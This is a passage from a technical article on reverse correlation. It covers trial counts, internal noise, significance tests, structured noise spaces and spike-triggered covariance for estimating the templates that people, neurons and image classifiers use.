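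Social psychologists typically use only 300 to 1,000 trials. Their noise is smoother and depends on 4,092 numbers instead of one per pixel. If we treat those numbers as the dimensions and assume a template uses all of them, 300 trials would give a cosine of about 0.21 and 1,000 trials about 0.37, even without internal noise. People may look mostly for a few coarse features in a face, and the estimate of those features would then be better than these figures suggest. The fine detail in one person's image is probably mostly noise.

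Lick, Carpinella and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, tested how image quality changes with the number of trials. They showed 36 students up to 700 pairs of noisy pictures of a body seen from behind, and asked which picture in each pair looked more like a woman. For each student, they computed images from the first 100, 300, 500 and 700 trials, averaging the chosen noise into a "female" image and the rejected noise into a "not-female" one. Separate groups of online raters then judged whether each image showed a man or a woman. The measure was *d*′, which is zero when raters cannot tell the two kinds of image apart and rises as they get better at it.

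It was 0.64 with 100 trials, 0.97 with 300, 0.99 with 500 and 1.04 with 700. Only the differences between 100 trials and the larger numbers were statistically reliable. Lick and colleagues suggest that 300 trials may be the best compromise for this task, but they warn against applying that number to faces or other kinds of noise. Bodies differ mainly in outline, which this noise varies well.

By the formula, the cosine should keep rising, from about 0.21 at 300 trials to 0.31 at 700. But if raters need only a rough impression of the waist and shoulders, their ratings may stop improving long before the rest of the template is accurate. A plateau in ratings therefore shows that the image is good enough for that judgement, and an investigator looking for something unexpected, like a tag in the corner, would be unwise to stop there.

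### When one answer is rare

The table assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. For any other response rate *p*, the factor π/2 in the formula becomes

*p*(1 − *p*) / *φ*(*t*)²

where *t* is the point on the standard bell curve that leaves a fraction *p* of the area beyond it, and *φ*(*t*) is the height of the curve there. An answer that the observer gives to one stimulus in ten needs 1.9 times as many trials as an answer given to half of them. For one in a hundred the ratio is 8.9, and for one in a thousand it is 56.

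If a model answers "yes" on one trial in a thousand, a 784-pixel template needs about 295,000 trials to reach a cosine of 0.9, but only about 295 of them are "yes" trials. At a response rate of one half, the same match takes about 2,600 "yes" trials. Each rare "yes" is far more informative because the noise had to resemble the template strongly to produce it. Most trials are spent waiting for a "yes", so starting from a base image that raises the rate from 0.1% to 10% would cut the total about thirtyfold, though the result would then depend on the base image. If a classifier never gives a label to noise, as happens with some of the thousand ImageNet labels, more trials may never help.

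*Optimal methods for calculating classification images* (Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, 2002) shows how the signal-to-noise ratio of a classification image depends on the number of trials, the observer's internal noise and the performance level. Here the signal is the part of the image that comes from the template, and the noise is the chance error. The analysis favours strong external noise, which makes internal noise matter less, and a task hard enough to produce plenty of errors.

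By the formula above, an experiment needs more trials when the observer is correct more often. Suppose that two signals are equally common and the observer has no bias. At 75% correct, the level at which Varnet and colleagues kept their listeners, the experiment needs 18% more trials than at pure guessing. At 90% correct it needs 86% more, and at 99% nearly nine times as many. Going below 75% saves relatively few trials, and people may lose track of what they are looking for if they can hardly ever see it.

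If *γ* = 1 and the internal noise stays fixed, doubling the amplitude of the external noise cuts *γ*² from 1 to 0.25 and reduces the number of trials needed by about 37%. The reduction is usually smaller in people, because part of their internal noise grows with the external noise. The experimenter also has to make the signal stronger to keep performance at the same level.

### Measuring internal noise

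The share of repeated stimuli that get the same answer gives an estimate of *γ*. The external contribution to the score is identical on both showings and the internal contribution is new each time, so the two scores have a correlation of 1/(1 + *γ*²). For a linear observer who says "yes" half the time, the expected agreement is

*A* = ½ + (1/π) arcsin[1/(1 + *γ*²)]

which we can turn round to get

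*γ*² = 1/sin[π(*A* − ½)] − 1

Agreement of 80% implies *γ*² ≈ 0.24, so internal noise adds about a quarter to the number of trials. At 60% agreement, *γ*² is about 2.2, and the experiment needs more than three times as many trials as it would without internal noise. The estimate of *γ*² is fairly rough. With 500 repeated pairs and a true agreement of two-thirds, one standard error either way gives a range of 0.8 to 1.3. The calculation also has to allow for bias, because someone who always answers "yes" will give the same answer both times on every pair.

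Internal noise can also vary during an experiment. *Alpha-Band Phase Modulates Perceptual Sensitivity by Changing Internal Noise and Sensory Tuning* combined repeated stimuli with reverse correlation in six observers, who each did 6,020 trials while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The observers responded more consistently to identical stimuli at certain phases of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of roughly ten cycles a second. A single value of *γ* is therefore an average over moments with more and less internal noise.

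An ordinary image classifier has no internal randomness, apart from rounding that occasionally changes a very close decision, so *γ* = 0 and there is no point in repeating a stimulus. The formula can still be too optimistic for such a network because it also requires a linear observer. Any part of the response that a single template can't capture will vary from image to image and make the average noisier, much as internal noise would, even though it is identical whenever the same image is repeated.

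When a chat model samples its answers, averaging repeated ratings of each stimulus reduces the internal noise, but using the same number of presentations for new stimuli improves the template more. Averaging *m* ratings per stimulus multiplies the total number of presentations needed for a given cosine by (*m* + *γ*²)/(1 + *γ*²). With *γ* = 1, showing each stimulus twice takes 50% more presentations than showing each one once. A few hundred repeats are still useful for estimating *γ*, but the remaining trials should use new stimuli.

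### Assuming a smooth or sparse template

The formula describes simple averaging, which treats every pixel as a separate unknown. Real templates often have more structure. As Varnet and colleagues recount, Knoblauch and Maloney proposed fitting classification images with generalised linear models, and then adding the assumption that neighbouring weights are similar. (With smooth functions in place of separate weights, these become generalised additive models.) The fit looks for the weights *w* that maximise

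log-likelihood(*w*) − *λ* Σ (*w*ⱼ − *w*ₖ)²

The log-likelihood measures how well the weights predict the recorded answers. The sum over pairs of neighbouring pixels penalises abrupt changes, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Investigators usually choose *λ* by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts trials left out of the fit.

A smooth template needs fewer trials because it has fewer effective dimensions. As an extreme case, suppose a 28 by 28 template consists of 49 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, with one weight per block. Averaging within the blocks leaves 49 unknowns instead of 784, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 330 trials instead of 5,250.

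The same assumption distorts the estimated template when it is wrong. If a classifier relied on one pixel, block averaging would spread its weight over sixteen, and the cosine could never exceed 0.25 however many trials the investigator ran. Block averaging would similarly blur fine lettering in a source tag. A penalty whose strength is chosen from the data is less rigid than fixed blocks, but with few trials it will still favour a soft blob over thin strokes.

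Another assumption is sparsity, which means that most weights are zero. It is usually imposed by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. If only *k* of *d* weights matter, the number of trials needed grows roughly with *k* log(*d*/*k*) instead of *d*. For 20 pixels out of 150,528, this is about 180, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the method. The compressive-sensing method of Roop and colleagues uses the same assumption. If the weights are spread thinly over the whole image, the assumption is wrong, and the fit may set many small but real weights to zero.

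As trials accumulate, the data outweigh either penalty and the advantage fades. But for a machine without internal noise, fitting has another advantage over averaging. With yes/no answers and many more trials than pixels, requiring the weights to reproduce every answer narrows down the template quickly. The angle between the estimate and the template shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*, compared with the square root of *d*/*n* for averaging. If an exactly linear system reports its numerical score, ordinary regression can recover the template exactly from *d* trials, which supply *d* equations for *d* unknowns.

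Nobody knows the true template of a system under study, so the cosine has to come from the data. One way is to compute separate classification images from two halves of the trials. If the cosine between the halves is *r*, the match between the full image and the template is about √(2*r*/(1 + *r*)), so *r* = 0.5 suggests a match of 0.82. Another way is to predict the answers on new trials. For an unbiased linear observer, an estimate with cosine *c* should predict a share

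½ + (1/π) arcsin[*c*/√(1 + *γ*²)]

of them correctly. The observer in Roop and colleagues' face data whose average predicted 56% of answers would, by this reckoning, have an estimate with a cosine of about 0.19 without internal noise, or 0.27 with *γ* = 1.

### Averages that look meaningful by chance

The experiment produces an image even if an observer answers at random, and the usual way of displaying that image hides the fact that it is only noise. The values in an average of noise are tiny, so *Visualising mental representations* recommends stretching them to match the brightness range of the base image before combining the two. If the software stretches each person's image separately, an image made from random key presses has as much contrast as any other, and its blotches can easily look like a frown or a heavier jaw on the base face. Using one scaling factor for everyone avoids this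 and leaves the weak images looking much like the base face.

Testing each pixel separately produces many false positives. At the usual 5% level, about 39 of the 784 pixels in the small image would appear significant by chance alone, as would about 7,500 of the 150,528 in the large one. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pixels, which raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to about 4 for the small image and 5.1 for the large one.

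With that correction, a template that spreads its weight evenly needs many more trials than one that concentrates it on a few pixels. If all 784 pixels matter equally, each one is only about 2.8 standard errors from zero after 10,000 trials, so most would fail the corrected test even though the image as a whole has a cosine of 0.94. It would take nearly 20,000 trials for half of them to pass. If a small source tag of 16 pixels carries all the weight, those pixels typically reach the threshold after about 400 trials.

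A permutation test makes fewer assumptions:

1. Compute the classification image and note its largest absolute pixel value.
2. Shuffle the answers among the trials, so that they no longer belong to the noise patterns that produced them. If the trials contain two signals, shuffle within each signal.
3. Recompute the image and note its largest value again.
4. Repeat the shuffling a few thousand times.
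5. Treat a pixel in the real image as significant if it exceeds the largest value found in 95% of the shuffled images.

Taking the largest value each time automatically accounts for the number of pixels and any correlations between them. The test also needs no new answers from the observer, which helps when each query costs money. An investigator can replace the largest pixel with another statistic, such as the size of the largest bright patch, but should choose it before looking at the image.

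To test an image as a whole, Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, introduced a measure called infoVal. It relies on the length of the average noise pattern. When an observer chooses consistently, the chosen patterns resemble each other and their average stays long. Random choices mostly cancel out. The researcher simulates 10,000 participants who answer at random to the same stimuli, computes the length *x* for each, and then calculates

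infoVal = (*x*(observed) − median *x*(simulated)) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. About 5% of random responders should have an infoVal above 1.96, and Brinkman and colleagues found 4.8% in simulations with 1,000 trials. When the simulated participant answered at random on 62.5% of trials and correctly on the rest, infoVal detected the signal 97.5% of the time. The detection rate was 56% with 75% random answers and 11% with 87.5%. The original software measured length by adding up absolute values instead of squares. *Erratum to: Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, by Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues, reports almost identical error and detection rates when the simulation is repeated with the correct length. The free R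 package rcicr now includes the corrected version, and *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox* (2026) documents a release from September 2026.

Brinkman and colleagues also applied the measure to 151 real people, each of whom did 1,000 trials choosing the more male or more female of two noisy faces. Images with higher scores were easier for other people to recognise, and came out more alike when the same person repeated the task. But only 68% of the participants in the laboratory and 54% of those online scored above 1.96, and the remaining images were statistically indistinguishable from random key-pressing. More trials might not have helped. In the simulations, a person who concentrates for 150 trials and then answers at random has a nearly 100% chance of detection in a 300-trial task, but only about 74% in a 500-trial task, because the extra trials add only noise. Neural networks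 avoid this problem because they do not lose concentration during a long task.

Detecting that an image contains something takes far fewer trials than estimating what it contains. In white noise, an ideal linear observer should reach an infoVal of 1.96 after about 120 trials with 784 pixels and about 1,700 trials with 150,528 pixels, because the number of trials needed grows with the square root of *d*. After that many trials, the expected cosine between the image and the template is only about 0.3 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, so a significant infoVal doesn't guarantee that the visible shapes belong to the template.

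Passing the test means even less for a deterministic network, because a network with random, untrained weights also responds consistently. If the untrained network's responses depend at all linearly on the pixels, enough trials will give it a significant infoVal. Comparing a pattern with the images from untrained copies of the same network is a more useful way to show that the pattern reflects training.

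### Rating group averages

Many psychologists average the images of all participants in a group because the result is much clearer. If thirty people completed 1,000 trials each and all shared one template, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.91 for the average, up from 0.37 for one person. A second group then rates the averages, for example on how trustworthy each face looks. *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone and colleagues, 2020) showed that this design produces too many false positives. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports Cone and colleagues' estimate that about 66% of past research might have the problem.

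Each group contributes only one image. Two averages always differ a little by chance, and every rater sees the same difference. Suppose chance differences between two group images have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the rating scale, and raters' individual difference scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A test that treats the raters as the only source of error would then give false positives 17% of the time with 25 raters, 38% with 100 and 63% with 400. The rate rises because more raters measure the accidental difference more precisely.

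As a remedy, Cone and colleagues recommend having raters judge each participant's own image, so that the analysis can account for how much participants vary. Likewise, someone comparing two methods of training neural networks should train several networks with each and keep their images separate, instead of asking people to describe one average per method.

Individual images are noisier, so the number of trials matters again. Schmitz and colleagues tried to get more from each trial by showing 12 or 20 noisy faces at once and asking for the best match. Independent judges rated the images as good as those from the usual two-face task in one experiment, and better in another. In theory, an ideal linear observer who picks the best of 12 independent patterns needs about a quarter as many trials as one who chooses between a pattern and its inverse. Needing fewer trials saves a person time, because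 people can scan a dozen faces quickly. It would save little with a classifier that has to process each of the 12 images separately, and nothing if the classifier already outputs a score for every image.

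## Choosing what to randomise

The number of trials needed to estimate a template grows with the number of values that vary independently, so an investigator can save trials by varying fewer values. Instead of randomising 50,176 grey pixels, they could randomise a few hundred coarse patterns, or the settings of a program that draws faces. Choosing what to randomise is the main design choice in reverse correlation, because something that never varies cannot show up in the result.

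The linear observer model shows what the saving costs. Suppose that each stimulus is

*x* = *x*₀ + *Bz*

where *x*₀ is a fixed base image, *z* is a list of *m* random numbers, and each column of the matrix *B* is the pattern of pixels that one of those numbers controls. The observer's weighted sum is then

*w·x* = *w·x*₀ + (*B*ᵀ*w*)·*z*

The first term is the same on every trial, so the answers depend on the noise only through *B*ᵀ*w*. Each of its *m* entries measures how much the template overlaps with one of the patterns. Any part of the template that overlaps with none of the patterns does not affect *B*ᵀ*w*, so no number of trials will recover it.

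The table gives typical sizes for five kinds of noise. The trial counts assume about 6.7 trials per dimension, with dimensions that vary independently and equally. In every row except the first, the cosine measures the match only to the part of the template that the noise can reach.

| What varies | Numbers varied | Trials for a cosine of 0.9 | What cannot appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels, 224 by 224 | 50,176 | 336,000 | Colour |
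| Sinusoids at several scales | 4,092 | 27,000 | Detail finer than the finest sinusoid |
| Principal components of scenes | 900 | 6,000 | Patterns the chosen components leave out |
| Input code of a face generator | 9,216 | 62,000 | Anything the generator cannot draw |
| Channels of an image classifier | 1,024 | 6,900 | Anything the channels do not respond to |

### Pixels, sinusoids and tailored noise

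White pixel noise can recover any pattern of pixel weights from a linear observer, including weights on a source tag in a corner of the image. But it almost never produces anything that looks like an object. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2014) add in *Visual Noise from Natural Scene Statistics Reveals Human Scene Category Representations* that the noise's unnatural look may change how people do the task. A classifier trained on photographs may also respond to white noise in ways largely unrelated to how it responds to photographs.

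Sinusoids and Gabor patches (striped patterns that fade out towards the edges) concentrate the variation in broader shapes. They suit faces and bodies, and researchers have also used Gabor noise on digit classifiers. In a 128 by 128 pixel image, patterns with at most eight cycles across the image make up 197 of the 16,384 dimensions. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 1,300 trials with noise limited to those patterns, compared with 110,000 with white noise. However, the limited noise can't reveal small lettering.

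An investigator could get part of this saving by running white noise and smoothing the result afterwards. Coarse noise also puts all of its contrast into patterns that might change the answer, so the observer's internal noise matters less. Its disadvantage is that a second analysis cannot recover finer detail, as it could by smoothing white-noise data less.

Using a base image also reduces the number of trials needed, but it biases the result towards that image, as described earlier. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) puts the reduction at tenfold, from thousands of trials to several hundred.

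The noise can also be fitted to the base image. *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image* (Duwell, Gurariy and Greenberg, 2024) found, in simulations with striped patterns, that noise worked best when its features resembled those of the base image. *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2025) then introduced a program that samples patches of the base images at several sizes and combines them into noise with a similar mix of coarse and fine variation. In tests with simulated observers judging coarse stripes, fine stripes or smiling faces, this tailored noise worked better in all three tasks than white noise or noise tailored to a different task. It gave interpretable images within 1,000 trials, instead of the usual 5,000 to 10,000.

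*Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments Revealing Differences in Object Grouping* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) later tested tailored noise with people, who judged which way a pair of rectangles was tilted. Tailored noise again produced readable images from fewer than 1,000 trials, while white noise did not produce them even with all 3,750.

"Readable" here means that the images showed structures from the base images, as one would hope if people were using the rectangles. Readability would be a poor measure for an observer who was using something else. Duwell and Greenberg warn that the choice of noise can filter which features appear. Photographs contain mostly coarse variation, so noise tailored to a horse picture would barely disturb the fine strokes of a source tag.

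### Breeding scenes from principal components

Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a collection of images. Greene and colleagues took 4,200 photographs of streets, forests and mountains, described each as a sum of 1,328 Gabor patches, and kept the first 900 principal components. Giving each component a random value produces noise with some of the structure of real scenes.

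They also let people's answers determine which noise came next, using a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate 100 random images and show them in pairs, about 250 in all. For each pair, the person picks the image more like the target.
2. Fill the next generation with copies, favouring images that the person picked often.
3. Cross some of the copies, taking the odd-numbered components from one image and the even-numbered ones from another, and change others slightly.
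4. Replace some images with fresh random ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early.
5. Repeat with the new generation.

After five generations, or about an hour's work, a program was right 80% of the time about which of three photographs a person had been trying to copy, compared with 33% for guessing. Five people, including two of the researchers, who had also copied the photographs, then imagined a typical street with no picture to copy. For four of them, the photographs in the collection most similar to their final image were nearly all of streets or country roads. People were also better at spotting real streets in a brief flash when the streets resembled their own final image. That could partly be because typical streets are easier for everyone to spot, since the final images also resembled the average of 20,000 street photographs.

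Structured noise makes high correlations more likely by chance. Five per cent of the purely random images had a correlation of 0.68 or more with one of the target photographs. With white noise of the same size, the corresponding correlation would be about 0.013. Any result from structured noise therefore needs to be compared with random samples of the same noise, as Greene and colleagues did.

The study used 900 components because people could still sort scenes into forests, mountains and streets just as accurately with that many. This makes sense for studying people, but a neural network may depend on the detail that people don't need. The finest patches had only 11 cycles across the image.

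### Faces and objects from generative models

A generative model trained on many photographs can turn a list of random numbers, called its input code, into a new picture of the same kind. Randomising the code produces stimuli that look like faces or objects instead of static.

Albohn and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a face generator, to make 300 faces with neutral expressions. Six people sorted them into trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither, and five others sorted them into masculine, feminine or neither. For each person, the researchers subtracted the average latent code of the "untrustworthy" faces from that of the "trustworthy" ones, and added multiples of the difference to the average "neither" face. The results look like photographs. As expected, people's versions of a masculine face were more alike than their versions of a trustworthy one.

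The sharpness of these pictures is little evidence of their accuracy, because a generator can turn even a poor estimate into a convincing face. With pixel noise, a poor estimate would look like noise. Each code has 9,216 numbers, and if these all varied independently and equally, 300 trials would give a cosine of only about 0.14. The estimate is probably better than that, because each stimulus was a blend of ten real faces with some noise added, so much of the variation was along directions in which real faces differ.

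When the pool of stimuli contained too many smiling faces, the resulting faces smiled too, so Albohn and colleagues switched to neutral faces. Toothy smiles still appeared in the most trustworthy faces. The researchers suggest that people had responded to neutral faces that happened to look slightly happy. The generator may also have contributed, because each number in its code changes several visible things at once. A direction that mainly softens the features could also add a smile.

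Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, combined a generator with another way of adapting the stimuli. A person sees the current image and a new one, usually made from a nearby code, and picks the better example of, say, a bird. The chosen image becomes the current one. Suppose people pick the new image with probability

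*p*(new) / [*p*(new) + *p*(current)]

where *p* measures how well an image fits the category. Then, in the long run, the chain of images visits each code in proportion to its fit. The chain spends most of its trials on plausible birds, whereas ordinary reverse correlation keeps comparing arbitrary images.

The researchers collected about 4,160 choices for each of ten categories, and ran ordinary reverse correlation with the same number of trials in the same generator. They used the average codes to sort real photographs from Flickr, in two groups of five categories. Sorting with the averages from the chains was correct 37% of the time in one group and 42% in the other, compared with 30% and 26% for the ordinary averages and 20% for guessing. The ordinary averages did better on some categories, including cars (62% against 32%). Peterson and colleagues caution that a generator may lack some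 of the features that people use, and no way of choosing stimuli within it can make up for that.

Breeding also works with simpler noise. In *A genetic algorithm to uncover internal representations in biological and artificial brains*, Maiello, Storrs and colleagues (2022) crossed noise samples in which people had reported seeing a target. They report that this converged faster and produced sharper images than averaging, and that image classifiers could identify which digit a person had in mind.

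In plain reverse correlation, every noise pattern is independent of the earlier answers, so the average has a known relation to the template and shuffling the answers gives a valid test. Neither is true of these adaptive methods, because earlier answers determine later stimuli. A few accidental choices at the start can also shape the rest of the search. Running several searches from different random starts helps to show which patterns recur. Peterson and colleagues ran four chains per category for the ten-category test.

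### Turning random features into images

Experimenters can also randomise the features that a vision system computes. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2015), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, drew 150,000 random feature vectors and used a program to turn each one into an image with roughly those features. Online workers marked the images in which they saw a car. Subtracting the average features of the unmarked images from those of the marked images gave a car template. A picture made from this template shows a vehicle-like shape on a dark road under a lighter sky.

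A template in feature space can be applied directly to real photographs, because the same program computes their features. Vondrick and colleagues scored the templates by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when pictures of the object rank above the others. The car template scored 27.5, compared with 7.3 for chance, and the person template scored 65.6, compared with 32.3 for chance, although no photographs of cars or people had gone into either average.

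The experiments used two feature spaces. One was HOG, a hand-designed description of the directions of edges in each part of an image. The other was a late layer of a neural network trained on labelled photographs, which also represents colour. For fire hydrants, the HOG template scored 0.8 and the network template 5.9. For bottles, HOG scored 15.9 and the network 6.0. The network's hydrant template favoured red objects, which helped, while its bottle template favoured blue ones, which didn't.

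When workers looked for a "sports ball" in the network's noise, the average from workers in India was red, like a cricket ball, and the average from workers in the United States was orange or brown, like a basketball or an American football. The instruction hadn't mentioned colour. HOG noise could not have shown this difference, because HOG doesn't record colour.

### Letting people type what they see

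Most of these experiments still required choosing a category such as "car" in advance. Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, removed that step. They also randomised 1,024 channels from a middle layer of an image classifier instead of the 50,176 pixels. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. The classifier was adversarially robust, meaning it had been trained to be less sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Robustness seems to be necessary for turning features into images that people can make sense of.

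Their procedure had five steps:

1. Draw a random value for each channel, keeping the spread and the correlations found in real photographs.
2. Start from faint noise and adjust the image 1,500 times, until its average channel activations are close to those values.
3. Show the image for five seconds and ask the person to type one to three things they saw in it.
4. Look up each word in a word embedding, which assigns similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts, and average the lists.
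5. Relate the numbers for the words to the numbers for the images.

One hundred people each saw 100 images, all different, and typed 2,578 distinct words, most often "grass" and "sky". For the last step, the researchers reduced each image to 213 numbers *v*ᵢ, using the activations of the sampled layer and a slightly higher one, and each answer to 127 numbers *s*ᵢ. They then computed the matrix *M* = Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢᵀ. For a concept whose word has the numbers *s*(*c*), the associated visual features are

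*M s*(*c*) = Σ [*s*ᵢ · *s*(*c*)] *v*ᵢ

This is a version of the spike-triggered average. It weights each image by how similar in meaning the words someone typed for it are to the word of interest. An image labelled "pond" therefore also contributes to "lake", and the method can produce a picture for a word that nobody typed. A final program draws an image that pushes the channels strongly in the resulting direction.

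Fifty new participants then saw pictures for 350 concepts and chose between the right label and a random wrong one. They were right 88% of the time for the 250 most-typed words, and 74% for 100 words typed fewer than ten times. They scored above chance on 270 of the 350 concepts. They were always right for "bird", "building" and "people", but right only 25% of the time for "feet". Since the wrong label was random, many of these choices were probably easy. In a harder test, another fifty people wrote their own labels for the 100 most-typed concepts, and the most common label was exactly right for 37 concepts, compared with about one expected by chance.

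Caplette and Turk-Browne also checked that their image-drawing program wasn't producing recognisable objects by itself. They shuffled the answers among the stimuli and drew new pictures. For 35 of 45 concepts, people gave the correct label more often to the real picture than to any of three shuffled ones.

They report an average of 37 trials per concept, compared with the 20,000 that each person needed for an S in pixel noise. The method does need fewer trials, but 37 would not be enough to reconstruct one concept. That figure is the 10,000 trials divided by the 270 recognised concepts, and every trial contributed to every concept through the word embedding. The two experiments also had different aims, since the 20,000 trials produced one person's S while the 10,000 came from a hundred people. When eight people did 750 trials each, the features recovered from the same person's data correlated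 at only 0.22, compared with 0.11 for different people.

### The network as observer

Caplette and Turk-Browne then repeated the experiment with the classifier as the observer. They gave it the same images and used the names of its three most probable classes, out of 1,000, in place of typed words. To compare the classifier with people, they split each dataset in half and correlated the visual features recovered for 100 common concepts. The correlation was 0.85 between the two halves of the classifier's data, 0.56 between the two halves of the human data, and 0.48 on average between the classifier and people.

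The human data are noisier, which lowers every correlation that involves them, so the 0.48 can't be judged by how close it is to the 0.56. If the network and the people had the same underlying associations, we would expect a correlation of about √(0.85 × 0.56) = 0.69 between them. The observed 0.48 is well below this, which is good evidence of a real difference, so a network's features for "dog" can't stand in for a person's. The result also shows that the procedure works on a machine without any human answers.

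Part of the difference between people and the network may come from the words available to each, rather than from what each detects. People could type anything, and mostly typed words like "grass" and "sky". The network could only output classes from a set that includes many breeds of dog but neither grass nor sky.

Typed words and a word embedding also reintroduce human vocabulary when the observers are people. Nobody chose the concepts beforehand, but the method can only return visual features attached to existing words, and in practice only to single words. A pattern that people saw but could not name would be spread across the words closest to it. With a network, an investigator can avoid this by recording a class score or the activation of a hidden unit and relating it directly to the 1,024 channels. That experiment still could not show, for example, that a tag only counts in the lower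 left corner, because averaging each channel over the whole image discards position.

### Whether structured noise chooses the concepts after all

A sceptic could say that randomising features with this kind of noise is an indirect way of testing concepts that people had already chosen. The classifier's channels developed while it learned to sort photographs into 1,000 named classes, and a face generator can only produce faces.

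This is partly true, but a space of features allows far more answers than a list of concepts. A list of 1,000 concepts allows 1,000 answers, while a space of 1,000 dimensions contains every weighted combination of those dimensions, most of which have no name. Fire hydrants weren't among the classes Vondrick and colleagues' network had learned, yet a recognisable hydrant emerged from its features. Greene and colleagues likewise found that a simulated observer could rebuild indoor scenes from components of streets, forests and mountains.

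Caplette and Turk-Browne defend the restriction by arguing that pixels offer greater freedom only in theory, because complex targets would take an unreasonable number of trials. This argument is persuasive for experiments on people, but much less so for experiments on a network that can process a million images with little compute. Pixel noise is worth running on such a network even if structured noise gives clearer pictures.

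The sceptic is right that the method can't reveal features outside the space being randomised. Suppose a horse classifier responds only to the source tag in an image and ignores fur. If the generator never draws tags or anything similar, the classifier's score is unrelated to the generator's code. The method then misses the tag, though the failure is obvious because the result is indistinguishable from noise.

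Now suppose that the generator learned from photographs in which most tags appeared on horses. One number in its code, *z*, adds 1 unit of fur and 0.4 units of tag, and no other number affects either. The classifier's score is then 0.4*z*. The experiment correctly finds that *z* matters, but a picture of the result shows 2.5 times as much fur as tag. Most people would conclude that the classifier recognises fur. Predicting its scores on new images from the same generator would not expose the mistake, because 0.4*z* is always the right score.

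### Repeating the experiment in a second space

The error only comes to light when fur and tag vary separately, so the experiment needs a second kind of noise:

1. Estimate what drives the response in one space, such as a generator's code.
2. Repeat the experiment in a space with a different origin, such as pixels or sinusoids.
3. Collect test inputs that neither experiment used. Real photographs are best, including some with parts removed or pasted in.
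4. Use each estimate to predict the system's responses to these inputs.
5. Compare the predictions with the actual responses, and inspect the inputs on which the two estimates disagree most.

The fourth step is easy with network features, because the network can compute them for any photograph. A generator needs an extra program to find the code for a given picture, and this step again loses whatever the generator can't draw. In the horse example, the generator's estimate would predict a high score for a furry horse without a tag, but the classifier would give it a low one. With enough trials, an estimate from pixel noise would put the weight on the tag.

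Two estimates can also disagree because of how they were calculated. Averages of natural-looking stimuli need a correction for correlations, and the simple correction is exact only for Gaussian noise. *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* compared filters estimated for the same nerve cells from white noise and from natural scenes. Another estimate came from maximally informative dimensions, a method that searches for the direction in the stimuli that carries the most information about the response. In all 40 cells, this estimate was closer to the white-noise filter than the corrected average from natural scenes was.

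*Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* (2025) compared five such corrections on human observers. Maximally informative dimensions and logistic regression did best, but even these gave misleading results in some plausible situations. Using one of these two methods in both spaces is therefore sensible before attributing a disagreement to a missing feature.

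Agreement between the two estimates is stronger evidence when the two spaces have little in common. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may both lack channels for a source tag, and estimates made in their spaces would then agree on the wrong answer. Pixel noise has no such gap, and a dictionary learned from the tested model's own activations could provide another set of coordinates. If both estimates predict the test responses poorly, the system may be using something outside both spaces, or it may be combining evidence nonlinearly.

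## When one average cannot describe the system

Some units respond equally to a pattern and its negative, for example to a dark stripe on a light background and a light stripe on a dark one. Suppose a unit responds whenever |*u·x*| > 1, where *u* is a template of length 1 and *x* is white Gaussian noise with variance 1 at each pixel. Then *u·x* follows a standard normal distribution, so the unit responds to about 32% of the stimuli. For every stimulus *x* that triggers the unit, −*x* also triggers it and is equally likely to occur. The expected average of the stimuli that trigger the unit is therefore zero. More trials bring the measured average closer to zero, and an investigator who relied on this average alone might conclude that the unit ignores the image.

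The template still affects how widely the triggering stimuli vary. None of them has a value of *u·x* between −1 and 1, so their variance along *u* is about 2.53 instead of 1. The variance is still 1 in every direction perpendicular to *u*, because the response doesn't depend on those directions. We can therefore find *u* by comparing variances, but not by comparing averages.

### Comparing variances

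Spike-triggered covariance makes this comparison in all directions at once. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, describe the procedure for nerve cells, and it works the same way for a unit in a network:

1. Collect the *N* noise patterns *n*ᵢ that triggered a response, and compute their average *n̄*.
2. Form the matrix *C* = Σ (*n*ᵢ − *n̄*)(*n*ᵢ − *n̄*)ᵀ / (*N* − 1), which records how each pair of pixels varies together among these patterns.
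3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of *C*. Each eigenvector is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that pattern.
4. Compare the eigenvalues with those of all the stimuli, which are all 1 for this white noise.
5. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ from 1 by more than chance would explain.

For a unit with graded activations *r*ᵢ, an investigator can use the average of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)*n*ᵢ*n*ᵢᵀ instead. Directions that don't affect the unit's activation then have an expected eigenvalue of 0.

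An eigenvalue above 1 usually means that strong values of either sign make the unit respond, as in the |*u·x*| example. An eigenvalue below 1 can mean that such values suppress the response, but an ordinary template also lowers the variance. For example, if a unit responds whenever *w·x* > 0, its triggering stimuli have a variance of only 0.36 along *w*, even without suppression. Schwartz and colleagues avoid this confusion by removing the direction of the average from the stimuli before computing the matrix.

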